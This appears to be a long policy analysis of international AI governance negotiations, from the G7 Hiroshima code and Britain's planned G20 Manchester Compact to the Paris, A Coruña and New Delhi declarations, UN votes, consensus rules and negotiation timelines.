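The G7's code of conduct for AI developers began with a loose mandate. At their summit in Hiroshima on 20 May 2023, the leaders told ministers to set up a working group and hold discussions on generative AI by the end of the year. They suggested subjects such as copyright, transparency and foreign disinformation. They did not ask for a code, although Coinspeaker's *G7 Nations Forge Ahead with AI Code of Conduct* (2023) dates the drafting of the code from this mandate. Their officials, chaired by Japan, could decide what the discussions would produce.

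The OECD wrote a preparatory study, based on a questionnaire to the G7 governments, that showed where their concerns overlapped. It published the study on 7 September, the same day the ministers announced that they would write a code for organisations that develop advanced AI.

By then others had been working on similar texts. On 31 May Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the European Commission, had said after a meeting with American officials that the EU and the United States would produce a draft voluntary code within weeks. No separate transatlantic code followed, and the two sides settled their wording in the G7 instead. On 21 July the White House had published eight commitments by seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

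The American list probably shaped the G7 code more than anything else. Each of its eight commitments has a counterpart among the code's eleven points: testing, sharing information about risks, security against intruders and insiders, letting outsiders report flaws, labelling AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks, and using AI for major social problems. Both texts use the phrase "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" in their points on public reporting. The dates and shared phrases make it likely, though not certain, that G7 officials worked from the American list.

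The remaining three points of the code cover companies' internal policies for managing risk, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property. The last of these reflects the leaders' interest in copyright. In May the leaders had not listed the most severe dangers (biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models) among their suggested subjects, but all three appear in the companies' July commitments and in the G7's October code. By borrowing from those commitments, officials adopted the priorities behind them and limited how much the code could change, because the leading American developers had already promised most of it.

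The public saw the draft late. On 13 October, the European Commission opened a survey on eleven draft principles, which correspond to the points of the code, and closed it a week later. That left ten days before publication, which was enough time to correct wording but hardly enough to add a subject or reconsider the structure.

The leaders approved the code in a written statement on 30 October, without meeting. They had not settled how to check whether organisations followed it. The EU was writing binding rules at the time, while the United States and Japan preferred a lighter approach. Vera Jourova, a European commissioner, had called the code a bridge until regulation was in place, according to Coinspeaker. A government has reason to want monitoring from the start if it sees a code as a bridge to law, and to avoid monitoring if it sees the code as an alternative to law.

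In the published text, a government that wanted monitoring could point to the G7 leaders' commitment to "develop proposals" for monitoring tools, in consultation with the OECD and others. A government that did not want it could point to the words "may explore", because the leaders encouraged organisations to support monitoring mechanisms "which we may explore to develop". The leaders also said that different jurisdictions could carry out the code in their own ways. The G7 did not launch a reporting framework until 2025.

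### What the code requires on testing

The code's first point deals with risks before and after release, including testing. Its main phrases are easier to judge separately.

| Words in the code | What an organisation should do | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| "Take appropriate measures" | Do something to find and reduce risks | Which measures are appropriate |
| "Diverse internal and independent external testing measures" | Use outside testers as well as its own staff | Who counts as independent and how much access they get |
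| "In particular before deployment" | Test before release, as well as at other stages | How long the tests last and what counts as passing |
| "Devote attention to the following risks as appropriate" | Consider a list of dangers, from chemical weapons to bias | Which dangers are relevant to its model |
| "Unreasonable risks" | Try to make sure that the system does not pose them | How much risk is reasonable |

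Treaty drafters normally use "shall" for a duty. The G7 mostly used "should", which expresses an expectation. In a few places, including the sentence listing the dangers, the drafters wrote that organisations "commit" to something. Governments wrote that sentence and no organisation signed it, so a company takes on the commitment only if it says it follows the code.

A developer that released an advanced model without any testing would clearly fall short of the code, but other breaches are hard to identify. A company could have its own staff test a model for a fortnight, give an outside firm limited access for two days, and publish both results. Critics might call this inadequate, but the code sets no minimum that the company would have missed. The code also does not require a developer to hold back a model that fails a test. It calls for "appropriate mitigation", which might mean a delay,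 a filter on certain requests or a warning to users.

The G7 text is looser here than the American one. The seven companies had promised to give "significant attention" to a similar list of dangers, and to test all major public releases of the models their commitments covered. The G7 version drops "significant" and adds "as appropriate". A reasonable explanation is that the code also covers universities, public bodies and small firms. A laboratory that builds a model for reading X-rays does not need to test whether it can help someone design a nuclear weapon. But the drafters could have allowed for this by setting stricter terms for the most capable models. Instead, they chose a qualifier that applies to everyone, including the companies best able to do the tests.

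### Four guardrails

Andy Burnham announced Britain's plan for the G20 at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, two months after he became prime minister. According to *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026), he called for "a single set of global principles and standards" on AI and compared the task with the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when G20 governments agreed on principles together and then implemented them at home. The comparison is only partly apt, because in 2008 banks were already failing, and finance ministries and central banks had decades of experience writing rules together. The oldest government institutes for testing frontier AI have existed for about three years.

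Before the speech, Burnham told reporters that Britain could act as an "honest broker" because of its expertise and its ties with the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). In New York he also named India, Brazil and the Commonwealth, according to *Burnham* in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. A broker normally helps others reach a deal without promoting a text of its own, but Britain now has an outline of its own text.

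On 30 November Burnham set out four guardrails for what he called the Manchester Compact to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of House of Commons committees. 10 Downing Street published them the next day in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Three of them closely resemble parts of the Hiroshima code, so British drafters could start with wording that seven G20 countries and the EU have already accepted.

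| Guardrail | Nearest point in the Hiroshima code | What negotiators would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Testing for self-replication | Who must be able to step in, and what a developer does with a system it cannot reliably stop |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Public reports and sharing of information on incidents | What counts as an incident, how quickly to report it and to which government |
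| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Independent external testing | Who chooses the experts, what they can see and whether they see it before release |
| AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Using AI for the world's greatest challenges | Whether developers may publish powerful models for anyone to download |

The first guardrail has no real precedent in the G7 text, but it may be the easiest to agree on in general terms. China has called for human control of AI since 2023, and Xi repeated the idea to Trump in November 2026. Agreeing on what control requires is harder. Burnham worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, told him in a letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current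 safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter.

A code that committed developers to keeping such systems under control would therefore commit them to a result that Britain's own experts do not know how to guarantee. Drafters can avoid this problem by specifying conduct instead, for example that a developer should not let a system train its successor until outside experts have reviewed the safeguards. Compliance would be easier to check, but the United States would find this much harder to accept than a sentence about human control.

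Despite its friendly wording, the fourth guardrail involves a dispute over whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models. Withholding the weights is one way to keep these models from criminals, because a developer cannot withdraw weights after publishing them. China defended the open release of models at Bletchley, and its delegation will probably put the passage in brackets if the British draft comes close to restricting open release.

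In November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published suggestions for legislation that included risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham's guardrails also include independent evaluation, but not managing the pace of development. He spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the committee hearing. Politico's sources say Burnham and his staff were still working on the guardrails that weekend, according to a summary by the Greek site Enikos.

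### Standards and a second set of principles

Burnham also promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards "for discussion" before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. Enikos reports that people familiar with the British plans told Politico that the first aim of the presidency would be an agreement on technical standards for advanced AI.

The timing is ambitious if "standards" has its usual technical meaning. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, a 2024 paper, describes these institutes as "safety-focused, state-backed, technocratic, domestic institutions". They can contribute to a standard but can't make it international on their own. The paper recommends working out which kinds of standard are missing and what policy they should serve before writing any. Andrew Strait, who worked at the British institute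 until August, expects something short of full standards, which he says would take years. A list of topics or a common method for one kind of test would be more realistic for December.

According to Enikos, some people in the British government see the work in two stages. The first would be standards that AI companies could largely police themselves, many of which are already under discussion. The second would be a formal global agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. Starting with the companies' standards makes an early result more likely. It also repeats what happened in 2023, when much of the text came from companies' promises before most governments had a say in it.

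Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* proposes that governments limit that influence by accepting the standards companies have offered but changing them substantially. The article cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Other governments also assess each member of the task force, and a bad assessment can make it harder for a country's banks to do business abroad. AI standards would have no such pressure behind them unless governments created it.

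King Charles has meanwhile sponsored a separate text, the Dumfries House Principles. He brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, ran confidential talks until the launch on 4 December (IT-Online, *AI leaders get behind AI principles*, 2026). The process took only about three months, partly because the organisers could choose the participants and no government had to agree to the result.

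The principles, which are not meant to shape a regulatory system, show the kind of sentence private drafting can produce. One passage quoted by The National reads: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." A developer and a hospital that uses its model could both endorse this while each believes the other should pay for most of the damage. A G20 text could easily borrow the sentence, but governments would still have to decide what is proportionate.

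### From Miami to Manchester

The leaders' summit in Manchester will take place on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa who also helped prepare the Bletchley summit, told Politico that sherpas usually hold their first meetings in December or January and the next in March. At these meetings, they tend to work out what leaders will try to agree in November.

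The Miami meeting is unlikely to advance the text much. The American hosts plan no separate session on technology, and the war in Ukraine will probably dominate now that Trump has invited Russia. Black expected something "very high level" from Burnham, such as a speech. British officials plan to promote the four guardrails in private conversations, which would let them gauge support.

The table sets what is known of the British timetable beside the G7's.

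| Step | Hiroshima code, 2023 | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate or first outline | Leaders' request for discussions, 20 May | UN speech, 22 September 2026, and four guardrails, 30 November |
| Preparatory work | OECD study, published 7 September | AI Security Institute's proposals, due before Miami |
| Decision on what kind of text to write | Ministers' statement, 7 September | Sherpa meetings up to March 2027 |
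| Public comment | One-week EU survey in October | None announced so far |
| Leaders' approval | Written statement, 30 October | Summit, 27–28 November 2027 |

In one respect, Britain is further along than the G7 was at the same stage, because it has named its four themes and said that it wants a compact. But some people whose support it would need doubt that the content is ready. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said that the four principles still needed a great deal of work. An anonymous MP from the governing Labour Party told Politico that the approach was a mess and that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. The MP may have other motives, but the complaint is easy to test. If it is accurate, Britain has yet to hold the informal consultations that should come before a zero draft.

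British officials also have to decide what form the compact will take. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham wants the group to sign it at the summit, while his office mentions only agreeing to it. Some members could decline to sign a separate document, but if the compact is a few paragraphs of the leaders' declaration, every member can put the wording in brackets to mark it as not yet agreed.

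The American position is the largest obstacle. Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs support from the United States and China. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. At the G20 meeting where ministers approved the Carolina Principles, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that policymakers should not treat every new technology "as a first-of-its-kind policy problem", TechRepublic reported. Burnham argues that the compact is needed because self-improving AI is such a problem.

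Britain also has trouble securing at home the independent checks it wants other governments to support. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' goodwill, and by September Anthropic had declined to give the institute access to its latest model before release, according to Koopman. Other governments may ask why they should support checks that Britain cannot yet require of the companies it works with most closely. A law giving the institute a right to test models would help Britain answer them.

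But few governments have as much expertise to offer as Britain. The Associated Press puts the budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British figure. Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries. Britain can provide that help without waiting for anyone's agreement, and a government that fears depending on systems it cannot test could find it more useful than a paragraph in a communiqué.

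### "Too late"

Burnham has questioned his own timetable. According to Enikos, he told the Liaison Committee that November 2027 would be too late to agree on guardrails. If so, Britain is planning to finish the compact after its own deadline. Reuters gave a milder account in The Straits Times, in which he acknowledged that the world could not wait until the summit to act. That would still allow the compact to come in November, as long as governments took other steps sooner.

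The drafting could move faster. G7 leaders approved the Hiroshima code without meeting, and G20 leaders held an emergency summit by video in March 2020 because of the coronavirus. Britain could also ask technology ministers to approve a first text in the spring or summer and leave the harder disputes for the Manchester summit. Sherpas normally work on the outline until March, but they would then have to settle it at their January meeting, and British officials would need a zero draft soon afterwards.

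The G7 wrote its code in a little over five months, but only seven countries and the EU took part, and much of the wording already existed. The G20 is larger and includes Russia and China. A compact finished by the summer would probably have to stay close to the Hiroshima text on reporting and outside testing, with a general sentence on human control. A detailed rule on self-improving systems, the danger that prompted Burnham's warning, would be the hardest part to finish by then.

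## How consensus works and what happens when a country refuses

The rule for adopting a text determines how much a single government's objection counts. Suppose 19 of 20 governments would accept a requirement that developers test frontier models before release, while the last would accept only a sentence welcoming such tests. If the group works by consensus, that government can block the requirement, leaving the group with the weaker sentence or nothing. If each government endorses the text separately, the host can choose between 19 endorsements of the requirement and 20 of the weaker sentence. In a vote, the requirement passes 19 to one. In the UN General Assembly, however, it would be only a recommendation, and the government that opposed it would probably carry on as before.

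### What a veto is worth

A veto gives a government the most leverage when it would be content with no agreement. The host usually would not be, because it has announced a text and would be embarrassed to finish without one. The United States could do without a G20 text on AI safety more easily than Britain could, which gives American negotiators an advantage in every argument over wording.

Countries that refuse have less leverage if the other members can go ahead without them. If 19 governments would sign the stricter rule on their own the next day, the 20th gains little by blocking it and might do better to stay and soften a few phrases. Britain's talk of a "coalition of the willing" could work as such a threat. It would be more convincing if Britain could name the members, and if they had more of the world's computing power than the countries that called for mandatory testing in September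 2026.

To use its veto, a member also has to attend and insist on it. The G20 issued a declaration at its November 2025 summit in South Africa even though the United States stayed away and Argentina, which took part, said publicly that it could not endorse the text.

Endorsement removes the formal veto, but the host wants some countries' signatures more than others. Hardly anyone notices if a small country refuses to sign an AI declaration. The American and British refusals dominated the news after the Paris summit in February 2025, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A host that wants to avoid such headlines will make concessions to the United States that it would not make to a small country, so a powerful state can have something close to a veto.

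Even a powerful state can lose a vote. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, although every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore.

### How chairs get past an objection

Chairs can often avoid a refusal by giving objectors less to object to, most easily by making the wording vaguer. The Paris statement changed in this way during its last few days. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a late draft that went to EU governments on 7 February, included the sentence "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance." In the final version, which the AI Action Summit (2025) issued under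 the same title four days later, participants only "take notes of efforts and discussions" in other forums. Diplomats take note of something when they want to acknowledge it without approving it. The draft claimed some joint work that might have been developed further, but the final wording commits nobody to continue it. It is unclear who asked for the change.

A chair who would rather not reopen a sentence can narrow it with a footnote. The Paris draft had one footnote, which limited the whole statement to civil uses of AI, and the final version has two more. One lists the nine countries that founded a "Public Interest AI Platform", a project to support shared data, models and other public resources. Without the list, readers could have assumed that every signatory had joined. Italy had complained a few days earlier that it did not know enough about the platform to decide, and the French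 may have added the footnote for governments in Italy's position. The other footnote links the phrase "multistakeholder dialogues" to an older UN process on the information society, presumably so that nobody had to agree on a new meaning for it.

According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), the EU's national delegations voted in writing on whether the European Commission should endorse the Paris statement for the Union. The procedure opened on 5 February, officials extended the deadline twice, and by the evening of 6 February every delegation had voted in favour. Italy accepted the text but recorded its doubts in a separate statement, which went into the minutes and did not affect anyone else.

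Under a silence procedure, by contrast, a government agrees to the text by not objecting before the deadline. A delegation with a minor complaint has to decide whether it wants to be the one that reopens the text for everybody. A short deadline also helps the chair, because a foreign ministry usually has to consult other ministries before it objects, and a small one may not manage this in time. The method works poorly against a government with a serious objection, which can break the silence with a single message. The chair must then negotiate again or drop the passage.

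Drafters can also leave out a disputed subject. Before the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain, an expert commission had recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS notes that the summit's final text omits this, and thinks this is because nuclear-armed states would not accept conditions on their arsenals. The text also omits the commission's proposal for a permanent forum. RSIS says a third proposal, for a central network of experts, is also missing, but the version REAIM (2026) published includes regional centres of excellence and directories of contacts, so the drafters kept part of that idea.

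If countries cannot agree on any wording, the chair can still issue a summary or an appeal in its own name, as the hosts did in Bridgetown.

### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris

The Paris statement was the first international document drafted since President Trump returned to office, according to Worldcrunch. He had taken office three weeks before the summit, so the French had little time to find out what his administration would accept.

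The United States had not issued a statement explaining its refusal when HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported on the summit that week. The closest thing to an official explanation is Vice-President JD Vance's speech in Paris. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reported that Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and said the United States would not let others turn American AI into a tool for "authoritarian censorship". The Paris statement contains no regulations, but it includes a promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", which the administration may have read as a call to police speech.

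Unofficial accounts are more specific. CSIS reports that the United States disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. In Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, an official from a signatory country who attended the talks also mentioned multilateralism. Most of these themes appear in the statement's title or among its six priorities, so if these accounts are right, the French could not have satisfied Washington by changing a few phrases.

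Britain officially objected that the statement did too little. A government spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Twycross (2025), a minister, gave the same explanation five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question, Clark (2025) added that Britain had tried to agree on wording that balanced opportunity with security but could not reach agreement on every part. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on work.

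Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement. Unique Tokens quotes a person close to the government who suggested that the wording was "too restrictive", which is nearly the opposite of the official reason. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration.

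The drafting history partly supports Britain's official explanation for not signing. A late change made the passage on governance less clear, and a statement limited to civil uses had little room for national security. But Britain could have signed and still called for something stronger, as governments often do, so a wish to stay close to Washington is a plausible second motive.

Published totals of the signatories range from 60 to 73, mainly because they differ in which organisations they include. The first French list has 73 numbered entries. Fifteen of them are organisations, such as the UN and the AI company Hugging Face, and Estonia appears twice, which leaves 57 countries. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) removes the duplicate and adds Cambodia, giving 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The BBC's "60 countries" probably counts these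 two bodies as countries. HCAMag gives 64, which is the number beside the last intergovernmental body on the French list, so its reporter may have counted everything down to that point.

The best-documented total is 58 signatory countries, 27 of them EU members. CSIS counts 61 "countries and regional blocs", while Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives a total of 63, made up of 61 countries and the two unions. A few governments may have signed late.

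### More detail and fewer signatures in A Coruña

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not endorse the *Pathways to Action* at the military AI summit in A Coruña. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed it on 5 February 2026. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and an undated list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) has 45. That is still well short of the 63 countries, including the United States, that endorsed the previous summit's blueprint in Seoul.

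China's record is less clear. RSIS states that China endorsed the first REAIM text, agreed in The Hague in 2023, and dropped out the following year. Waldersee describes the supporters at the first two summits together as "excluding China", but this probably applies to Seoul alone, because she refers to a "blueprint for action", the title of only the Seoul text.

The *Pathways* contain about 20 recommendations, including testing, training for operators, legal reviews of weapons and clear chains of command. Many are qualified. For example, states should share information on oversight "where consistent with national security" and explore visits to each other's facilities "where feasible". They should also "consider" risk assessments before deploying a system, so a government could follow the recommendation by considering an assessment and deciding against it. Even so, some governments were uncomfortable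 endorsing more concrete policies, according to Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process.

Delegates gave Waldersee another reason for the low number, besides the level of detail. They said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate over any joint agreement. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will not observe them. Five EU members are missing from the Spanish list: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. The first four border Russia and rely heavily on American military support, so both explanations could apply to them. But Finland, Norway and Ukraine also border Russia, and all three endorsed the text.

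### New Delhi gets both powers

By contrast, the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration at the end of India's AI Impact Summit two weeks later, along with 84 other countries and two international organisations. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) notes that the declaration contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 89 countries and the two organisations, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

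The Indian organisers did not know in advance how many countries would sign. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) begins with participants from "(number) countries", and the French draft a year earlier had "XX countries" in the same place.

The wording helps explain why the United States could sign. The declaration recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies that "enable innovation", both close to American positions. It treats AI's demand for energy as a reason to develop more efficient systems, whereas the Paris statement included a promise to make AI "sustainable for people and the planet". On risks, the declaration's signatories agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The day before the declaration came out, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios,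 told the summit that the United States rejected any global governance of AI, The Brussels Times reported. The United States could sign without changing that position because the declaration set no rules for it to follow.

### The UN votes

That same month, the General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel on AI without American consent. It had created the panel by resolution in 2025, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 experts. The Assembly often makes such appointments without a vote, as it did for two inspectors at the same meeting, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with Paraguay joining the United States in voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 members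 recorded no vote.

The American delegate called the panel and the UN's dialogue on AI governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not oppose only that one. Mexico regretted that anyone had requested a vote on the whole list, and Uruguay, speaking for the main group of developing countries, expressed similar regret.

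WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, along with Russia and China. The United States formally objected, but this did not change the appointments. A majority was enough because the UN can appoint experts and publish their findings without American permission. If the Assembly voted that developers should open their models to outside testers, it would need governments such as the United States to make developers comply.

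### Does consensus produce the lowest common denominator?

Chatham House notes that critics made this charge against two 2024 UN projects, the Summit of the Future and the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology. The four outcomes partly support the critics.

| Outcome | Rule | Content | Countries in favour | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, February 2025 | Endorsement | Broad priorities and a few joint projects | 58 | Declined | Signed |
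| A Coruña, February 2026 | Endorsement | About 20 recommendations on military AI | 45 | Declined | Declined |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsement | Voluntary initiatives without concrete commitments | 89 | Signed | Signed |
| UN panel, February 2026 | Majority vote | Appointment of 40 experts | 117 | Against | In favour |

Of the three summit texts, the most detailed had the fewest signatories, and the one without concrete commitments had the most. But at all three summits, a country could refuse to sign without blocking the others. India could have published a stronger declaration with fewer signatories, as Spain did, but it probably accepted a weak one because it wanted both powers to sign. Critics who blame consensus for weak texts are therefore only partly right. A host that wants every important country to sign can end up with a weak text under any rule, though consensus makes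 this worse by leaving the host no other choice.

A country can refuse to sign even a vaguely worded text. The Paris statement required very little of anyone, but the United States still refused to sign it, by most accounts because it disliked the themes. Britain said it did not sign because the statement was too weak. If that was the real reason, a chair who weakens a text to keep one government's support may lose the support of another that wanted a stronger text.

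The four texts also cover different subjects, which makes them hard to compare. The REAIM summits are a better comparison because the forum and the subject stayed the same. More than 50 countries endorsed the first text and 63 endorsed the second, but only 45 have endorsed the third, which was meant to turn the earlier principles into practice. Critics would expect this drop, but relations between the United States and Europe had also worsened in the meantime. The summit took place later than planned as well, and RSIS thinks the process lost some momentum during the delay.

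### What a weak text can lead to

Defenders of weak texts judge them by what governments do next. After New Delhi, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told AFP that the commitments might not be entirely substantial, but the most important thing was that governments were making any at all. Chatham House criticizes the UN's method but accepts that such negotiations show a willingness to talk and make further cooperation possible.

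Their best example is the Global Digital Compact, one of the texts that critics had called a lowest common denominator. It included plans for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The Paris signatories repeated those plans in February 2025, the General Assembly set up both bodies later that year, and by July 2026 the panel had its members and the dialogue had met in Geneva. The compact did not by itself make any AI system safer, but it gave 193 countries a regular meeting and a common source of evidence. The United States had turned against the panel by the time its members had to be appointed, and supporters could appoint them only because the Assembly can vote, an option the G20 does not have.

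The REAIM texts have also had effects outside their summits. The Netherlands and South Korea, which started the series, sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, and the second called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. The talks dealt with the same subject in a forum where China and the United States both have a seat, and countries that had never endorsed a REAIM text could take part.

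Weak texts can also make governments less willing to keep meeting. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for the AI summits to end, because so little had come of them, and for the work to continue through existing bodies such as the UN panel.

The language governments agree on can also lose words. In Paris the signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy". The New Delhi Declaration, as quoted by Daily Sabah, has "secure, trustworthy and robust", and seven months later the G20 ministers at Chapel Hill wrote of "secure and trustworthy" AI. The Brussels Times includes "safe" in its version of the New Delhi phrase, probably because of translation. Drafters rely on recent agreed language, so if British officials want "safe" in the Manchester Compact, other delegations can ask them why it should come back.

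## Why some voluntary texts take months and others take years

Britain has given itself 14 months to agree the Manchester Compact, from Andy Burnham's UN speech in September 2026 to the leaders' summit in November 2027. Even voluntary international commitments can take years, which is a common objection to such plans, but governments finished four of the eight voluntary texts compared below in a year or less. They finished three more in two to three years, and the eighth failed after more than six.

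### Nine negotiations timed

Each duration runs from when a government or international body announced or formally began the work that led to the text until states adopted it. For Bletchley, it starts with the announcement of the summit, since Britain had not yet proposed a declaration. The last row is a treaty, included for comparison.

| Text | Clock starts | Adopted | Time taken | States | Decision rule | How specific |
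|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Britain announces the summit, 7 June 2023 | 1 Nov 2023 | Just under 5 months | 28 and the EU | Endorsement | Low: shared concerns and intentions |
| Hiroshima code | G7 leaders ask for discussions, 20 May 2023 | 30 Oct 2023 | 5 months | 7 and the EU | Consensus | Medium: eleven points for developers |
| UN resolution 79/325 | Global Digital Compact promises a panel and a dialogue, 22 Sept 2024 | 26 Aug 2025 | 11 months | 193 | Majority possible, but no vote needed | High on how two UN bodies work, with no rules for developers |
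| OECD AI Principles | OECD committee decides to form an expert group, May 2018 | 22 May 2019 | 12 months | 42 | Consensus of members; others may adhere | Low: five principles and five recommendations |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Member states order a draft, Nov 2019 | 23 Nov 2021 | 24 months | 193 | Majority possible, but no vote needed | Medium: advice in eleven policy areas |
| Hague missile code | Missile-exporting states discuss an outline, Oct 2000 | 25 Nov 2002 | 25 months | 93 | Endorsement | High on notice of launches, low on restraint |
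| Autonomous weapons text | Parties agree the mandate, Nov 2023 | 4 Sept 2026 | 34 months | 128 parties to the convention | Consensus | Medium: a definition, prohibitions and safeguards |
| EU space code | EU governments approve a draft, Dec 2008 | Never; talks collapsed in July 2015 | 79 months | Over 100 at the last meeting | Endorsement planned | Medium: rules on debris and notification |
| Council of Europe AI convention (binding) | Preparatory committee set up, Sept 2019 | 17 May 2024 | 56 months | 57 and the EU in the talks | Consensus sought; ministers can adopt by two-thirds | Medium: general legal duties |

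The median for the seven voluntary texts that states adopted is 12 months.

Other starting points would change some of these figures a lot. British ministers opened formal talks on the Bletchley summit only in September 2023, and counting from then would cut its time to two months. Governments first held expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, so the text on those weapons took either under three years or more than twelve, depending on the starting point. People who say voluntary texts take years often count from the first discussion of a subject, while hosts who boast of speed count from the first draft.

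### Thirty days of talks in three years

The slowest of the adopted voluntary texts came from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its parties set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and endorsed eleven guiding principles three years later.

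In 2023 states gave the group a more definite task. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the mandate, which was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a treaty or a voluntary document, so states that wanted a ban and states that wanted no new law could both accept the mandate. But they then had to negotiate each paragraph without knowing whether it would become law.

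In 2024 the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a rolling text, a single draft that he revised after each round of talks. In remarks transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the group had met formally for ten days a year, or 30 days in all. That is about 3 per cent of the 34 months between the mandate and the agreement. At the UN's usual six hours of meetings a day, the group would have met for 180 hours, less time than G20 officials spent on the Ukraine passages of their 2023 declaration. In den Bosch also held many informal consultations, but the group spent much of the 34 months waiting for the next session.

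Delegations disagreed most about what counts as an autonomous weapon and what people must do to keep it under control. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes debates in September 2025 over both the definition and the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". These debates reflected an underlying disagreement about whether new rules are needed at all. Russia's delegate said there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise control. The United States and Russia preferred national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and the United States wanted flexibility on human judgment. Austria and others wanted a treaty.

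Support for a treaty grew during the talks. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's parties, or 55 per cent of them. But the group worked by consensus, so a majority could not decide the matter.

### What governments cut from the weapons text

The group reached consensus on the text in the last hours of its last session, which ended after midnight. The chair therefore dates the text to Friday 4 September 2026, while Reuters dates it to Saturday. Consensus shows only that nobody in the room objected. Reuters reported that the convention's 128 parties agreed on the text, but 128 is the number of states that belong to the convention.

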